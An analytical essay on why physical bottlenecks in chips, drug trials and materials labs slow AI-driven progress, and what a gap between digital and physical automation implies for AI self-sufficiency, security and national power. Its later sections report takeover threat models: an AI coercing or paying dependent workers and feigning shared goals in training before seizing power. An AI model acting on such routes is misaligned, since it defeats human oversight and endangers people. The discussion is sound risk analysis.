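Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and six months to make and test, and a fault in the first samples adds another six, for a total of 30 months. Designing it ten times faster would cut the total to about 14 months, and an AI that also caught the fault before manufacture would cut it to about eight. Checking therefore deserves almost as much attention as speed, and AI can do a good deal of it in simulation because engineers understand circuits well.

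Once a chip is designed, a factory still has to make it, and factory capacity for advanced chips grows slowly. Better designs can partly make up for the shortage of factories. If a new design does twice as many calculations per silicon wafer, it adds as much computing power as doubling the number of wafers would.

### AI-designed drugs

In drug development, design takes up a smaller share of the time, and testing takes far longer. Insilico Medicine (2026), which designs drugs with AI, says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a molecule worth preparing for human trials, compared with two and a half to four years using traditional methods. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

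Insilico Medicine's most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI picked the protein it targets and designed the molecule. According to Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, that took 18 months and would have taken three to four years with traditional methods.

The rest of the timetable looks ordinary. After the molecule is ready, Insilico's chief executive told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company chose the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. If AI saved 18 to 30 months at the start, it cut between an eighth and a fifth from a project that would otherwise have taken 12 or 13 years.

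Biology accounts for only part of the time that clinical trials take. About two years passed between the last patient's final visit in the previous trial and the start of Phase III in autumn 2026. Each of the 320 patients in Phase III will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the company expects recruitment to take 26 months. If it could recruit everyone in six months, the results would arrive 20 months earlier, about as much time as AI saved in designing the drug. AI might speed up recruitment by finding suitable patients in medical records.

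The best evidence that rentosertib works comes from a trial of 71 patients that passed peer review at Nature Medicine. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that after 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 less. Because the margins of error overlap (11 to 186 for the drug, −116 to 76 for the placebo) and the company ran the trial itself, the larger trial matters a great deal.

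### Do AI-designed drugs fail less often?

Higher success rates would help more than faster design. The drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, and regulators approve only around 12 per cent of the drugs that enter them, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If AI raised that share to 24 per cent, the same trials would yield twice as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before.

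So far the evidence is thin. A 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I, well above the usual rate for this phase, which mainly tests safety. About 40 per cent passed Phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, and this was no better than other drugs, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). But PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives Phase II pass rates of 45 per cent for biotech firms built around AI and 29 per cent for the whole industry.

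The two figures for AI drugs are close, so the disagreement is mostly about the normal rate. Either comparison could mislead, because small firms may pick easier diseases and each company decides when a drug is good enough to advance. Insilico's own chief scientific officer accepts that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, since too few have finished late-stage trials. Some have failed early. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the failure of one, a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS, as one of several prominent setbacks.

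No AI-discovered drug had full American approval by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition, because its inventors combined machine learning with conventional physics simulations. It still went through the usual tests. Its two Phase III trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries, according to AJMC (2026).

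### Automated laboratories

In materials research, AI has begun to run the experiments as well as design them. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the robots of a system called A-Lab mix powders, heat them and X-ray the results. Software then identifies each product and chooses the next recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab team reported that the system had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which the team described as new, in 17 days of continuous work.

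Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and several colleagues checked the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of its successes were known compounds that the software had misidentified. In the predicted crystals, different metals had separate, regular positions, whereas in the known compounds the metals share positions at random. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

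Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that human experts could analyse the patterns more accurately, but that his team had set out to show what a laboratory could do without them. His reply is fair about the robots, which did carry out the recipes quickly, but it doesn't support the claim to have made 41 new materials. If experts have to recheck each result, their time limits the pace of the work.

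Speed still matters, because computers can now predict far more materials than people can test. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. At A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try to make them all, and a thousand such laboratories would take just under four months.

Newer systems have aimed for useful properties rather than long lists of candidates. In 2025 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explored more than 900 mixtures in three months and ran 3,500 tests. It found a fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 protein-making reactions for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent, though they had tested only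 one protein.

These figures come from the teams that built the systems. A manufacturer would still need to find out whether the catalyst lasts for years and whether a plant can make it by the tonne. New materials have usually taken 10 to 20 years to get from discovery to market, and the robots mainly shorten the beginning of that process.

### Can simulation replace experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI to avoid much of the delay from slow experiments by simulating them, reanalysing old data and choosing new experiments carefully. They think it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to planning the most informative experiments.

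In their model, making technology advance ten times as fast initially takes about 21 times as much research effort, or about 80 times as much thinking if the amount of equipment and physical work stays fixed. They expect AI to multiply research effort by at least ten million within a decade of matching human researchers, so the increase from 21 to 80 hardly matters.

That conclusion depends on a formula in which enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If experiments are a bottleneck, a fixed number of laboratories would cap the pace however much the AI thought. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a more pessimistic assumption, that each tenfold rise in research effort adds the same amount to the pace. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is too close to their target of a tenfold speedup to settle the case,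 especially since new ideas also get harder to find.

Computer models have replaced some experiments in weapons testing and biology, but only after people had done a great many. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on supercomputers to judge whether its old ones still work. But it had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, and it still does smaller experiments to check the models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins after learning from roughly 170,000 that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

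Patients are much harder to simulate. According to City News Service, Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel prize for computer models of chemistry, said in 2026 that there are good models of atoms and proteins but none of people. He also said he would not be surprised if Phase III trial results became predictable within five years.

A Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, says it can already predict some of them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several drug trials before the results were known, and by October it had been right about five of six. It correctly predicted the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis had hoped would reach $5 billion a year in sales. Publishing forecasts in advance is a good test, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in nine, so it would take dozens of forecasts to show real skill.

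Even imperfect simulations could save time by helping companies drop weak drugs before an expensive trial, similar to the reduction in prototypes in the ten-year project. Replacing the final trial is a much bigger step, because a regulator would need to trust the model's predictions for drugs unlike those used to develop it.

AI can also learn more from each experiment, which seems more likely to work. In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University continuously changed the ingredients in its automated laboratory and measured the product every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. This works when a reaction takes seconds and sensors can follow it, but measuring more often won't speed up slow biological changes, such as those in a scarred lung.

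### Steps with a minimum duration

Some steps take a certain time however good the design is.

| Step | Time | What sets it | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Moderna's two doses | 28 days | immune response | a different schedule, after a new trial |
| Rentosertib's treatment period | 52 weeks | slow change in the lungs | an earlier sign of benefit |
| Making a wafer of advanced chips | months | thousands of steps in order | priority over other wafers |
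| Concrete reaching its standard strength | 28 days | a chemical reaction | faster-setting mixes |
| Notice of a meeting of American drug advisers | 15 days | government rules | a change in the rules |

Regulations can affect timing as much as biology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American advisers met to discuss Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its results, possibly in part because the meeting required advance notice. Governments could remove such a delay in an emergency.

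Relying on an earlier sign of benefit is riskier. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers the blood level of a particle linked to heart disease, but in September 2026 the company said the drug had not reduced heart attacks and strokes in a large trial. Doctors looking only at the blood tests would have judged it a success. BioinvestGPT's simulation made the same mistake in its only wrong forecast.

When a test cannot be shortened, developers can run more tests at the same time. An engineer who tests five coatings one after another, for a year each, needs five years. Testing 100 coatings at once takes one year, and the best of them may well beat the fifth in the series, though the engineer can't learn from each failure before choosing the next coating. Cheap robots would make it attractive to spend money to save time this way in materials and machinery. Running more tests at once is harder in medicine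 because each additional trial needs more people with the disease. Insilico already expects to spend more than two years finding 320 of them.

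## What follows if AI masters computers years before factories

Because testing and construction are slow, AI could do nearly all computer work for years while people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories. AI systems would then depend on people to keep them running. Researchers who worry that an AI might act against people disagree about how long this dependence will last and how much protection it offers.

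### When AI could sustain itself

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the end of this dependence as the point at which AI systems could keep making copies of themselves if every person suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz pure enough for chips, make the chips and build data centres. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI will more likely than not reach this point by early 2036.

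AI self-sufficiency depends on how many robots exist as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to build power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still built them all and few robots existed. Cotra doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation of the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. That looks optimistic, given how long chip factories take to build.

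*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Six years earlier, he had thought small delivery robots would soon be on pavements everywhere because they worked well, but they are still uncommon. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot that matches a person, he expects companies to need 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

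Lee also points to unwritten knowledge. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production if everyone in the industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. But trial and error is slow in chipmaking because a wafer takes months to pass through a factory.

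In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce at least a little without people. Without its staff, the biscuit factory would stop at the first jam today, but at adequacy it might still make a few packets a day. An industry reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

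AI could become self-sufficient at roughly the point where the industries that supply it reach adequacy, meaning they can run without people, even if people would still make them far more productive. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and chip and power production to reach it later.

### Could a hostile AI use the people it needs?

An AI that relied on people for important physical work would destroy itself by killing them all. Cotra accepts this, but thinks such an AI could still take control of the world. It could pay, persuade or threaten people to do the work, and direct them through cameras and earpieces.

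Many of the people an AI depended on would not need to know they were serving it. An engineer at a power station keeps an AI running just by going to work. People could use the AI's dependence against it only if enough of them stopped work together, or if a few had access to the right switches. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that dictators also depend on supporters, who can desert them. Some dictators have still ruled for decades, because it is dangerous to disobey alone.

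Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like researchers to map the work these people do and track how the number falls. If it fell to thousands, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to sustain the systems.

Lee doubts the number of people needed would fall that far, because the work is spread across many places. Even if machines did 99 per cent of each job, somebody would have to be at a particular mine in Chile, and others would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors. He thinks an AI would still need tens of millions of people even if it made every decision. But an AI that only had to survive until more robots were ready could perhaps use existing chips and stored spare parts, and do without most of those jobs for a few years.

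An AI might also need fewer robots. Cotra suggests it could direct laboratory workers to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades.

Dependence on people also gives a hostile AI a reason to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an AI could pretend to share its developers' goals during training and seize power later. A long period of dependence would give researchers more time to detect the deception, but good behaviour during that period would be weak evidence of what the AI would do once it no longer needed people. Forethought expects that AI could overthrow humanity sooner if industry grows faster, because many routes to a takeover require new physical infrastructure.

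### Attack and defence

AI can already attack computer systems well enough to worry governments. Binder notes that the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute test new models for such abilities. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, defines levels of cybersecurity capability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels.

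Attackers have also used AI against real targets. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Jones argues that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even though they delay its benefits. Damaging a single task can hold back everything that depends on it. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

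The constant-elasticity function from the weak-links model shows how large this difference can be. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks and starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if one task improves tenfold | Output if one task falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.79 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the improvement adds 10 per cent to output, while the damage removes almost half. The calculation exaggerates the effect of a short attack, because firms have stocks and backups. The harm depends heavily on how long repairs take. A company may restore its software within days but wait years for a new power transformer, so an attack that destroyed equipment would do much more harm if AI could not yet speed up factories.

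Some defences are mostly software, while others need equipment that somebody has to make and install.

| Threat | Mostly software | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking of banks and offices | finding and repairing flaws, restoring backups | little beyond spare computers |
| Hacking of factories and power stations | updates, monitoring | new controllers, manual switches, spare transformers |
| Engineered diseases | checking orders for synthetic DNA, analysing outbreaks | protective suits, pathogen detectors, lamps that disinfect air |
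| Drone swarms | detection and aiming programs | sensors, interceptors |

AI can help defenders with software work as quickly as it helps attackers, provided defenders have equally good models. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before an attacker sees it. But a fix works only once somebody installs it, and a factory may run on a controller so old that its maker no longer issues updates.

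The need for manual work also limits some attackers. Until robots improve, growing a dangerous virus will still require a person, even if an AI gives the instructions. But an attacker needs only one laboratory, whereas defenders may need protective equipment for billions of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to stockpile this equipment early and install indoor far-UVC lamps, which disinfect air with ultraviolet light.

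Armed drones in the billions are a more distant threat, and seem more likely after an industrial explosion than before one. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that eight billion insect-sized armed drones, one for every person on Earth, would fit in one large aircraft hangar. But that is 500 times as many drones as the world made in 2025, although very small ones might be easier to produce.

### What an industrial lead is worth

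If two otherwise equal countries double their output every T years and one starts L years earlier, the early starter will produce 2^(L/T) times as much as the other. In Binder's example, output doubles every year and the lead is two years, so the leader produces four times as much. The same lead gives a much larger advantage when the doubling time is shorter.

| Doubling time | Output relative to a rival two years behind |
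|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |

Binder expects the first doubling of output to take four to five years, so a two-year lead would at first give a country only about a third more output than its rival. If both countries doubled their output every year, the same lead would keep the leader's output at four times its rival's. The ratio rises over time only if growth accelerates. In an illustration by MacAskill and Moorhouse, output follows the curve e^(t²) and one country is one unit of time ahead. That country produces e^(2t+1) times as much as its rival, which is about 20 times as much at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

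Binder argues that such leads would matter for war because military power rests on industrial capacity. A country with few people but many automated factories could produce more weapons than a much larger rival. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead. In recent history, countries have taken roughly 30 years to double their output. But a country can double its output by building more of the same factories, which would give it twice as many of today's weapons rather than weapons 30 years more advanced.

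Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race in industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why it might. Such a state might make its people save more, leaving more output to reinvest, and ignore environmental rules that slow construction.

The earlier model of construction delays shows how this could happen. Suppose two countries of equal size would each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year without delays. The first begins its industrial explosion two years earlier, but its plants take two years to build, so the country's output doubles every 22 months. In the second, plants take six months to build and output doubles every 14 months. The second country catches up three and a half years after it starts, when both produce eight times their original output, and then pulls ahead.

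### Trade, copying and the willingness to build

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks what else a leading country would need to outgrow all the others. Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with each other grow as one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. If AI raised America's position as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, America's share would reach about 70 per cent.

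No country makes everything that industry needs. Advanced chips, for example, require essential steps in several countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. If output then doubled every year, a country would recover in about 19 months, so its government might accept the loss. But this estimate assumes that a country without ASML's chipmaking machines could grow at full speed immediately.

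In an analysis for Forethought, Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle to the leading AI country outgrowing the rest. The leader has to invent new technology, whereas others can buy a robot and take it apart, steal designs or train their own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. The leader's government could try to prevent this, but it would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Davidson tentatively concludes that the country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading.

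A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how easily secrets would spread. If AI did all the research, no employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The secrecy argument is good for research, but weaker for machines that customers can buy and dismantle.

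A longer gap between AI's digital and physical capabilities would probably help technology spread. As long as AI needed people to do physical work, American AI companies would earn more by selling their services to factories around the world. Forethought imagines American AI teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. Germany would then have the factories and much of the practical knowledge by the time robots could replace those workers.

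Willingness to build matters as much as access to designs. A country that invents the best robots gains little industrial power if its citizens block the factories and power lines. An alliance might also hesitate to outgrow everyone else, because that would set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding promises might overcome this fear.

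Automation could also shift power within countries. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would need citizens less, much as rulers with oil revenue can often ignore their people now. During the capability gap, office workers might lose this influence while builders, miners and soldiers kept it.

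### Does a longer gap give people more time?

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how uneven acceleration could affect human decisions by imagining the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

A delay before industry speeds up could give governments time to set rules for automated armies and produce protective equipment. They could also use AI to check facts, test policies and negotiate treaties before the physical dangers arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some agreements, such as those on sharing power, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. Countries may be more willing to share power while none of them knows who will win.

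But the gap could also be dangerous. Hackers would have powerful AI before factories could produce some of the defences against it, and office workers might lose their jobs years before robots made goods cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a leading country may start a war if it expects a rival to overtake it. A slow industrial build-up would give both sides more time to negotiate, but also to consider attacking. And institutions might waste the time. If a new generation of AI appeared every three months, a five-year gap would include 20 generations but perhaps only one or two elections.

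A longer gap would help if it came from robots arriving later, because that would postpone automated armies and self-sufficient AI and give governments more time to prepare for them. Getting the software earlier would only bring forward the dangers from hacking. In the invented example at the start, faster research widened the gap from ten years to thirteen but brought forward the dates for both office work and manual work, so governments had less time to prepare for either. If only the date for manual work had changed, slipping by three years, the gap would also have been thirteen years, but governments would have had three extra years to prepare for the robots.
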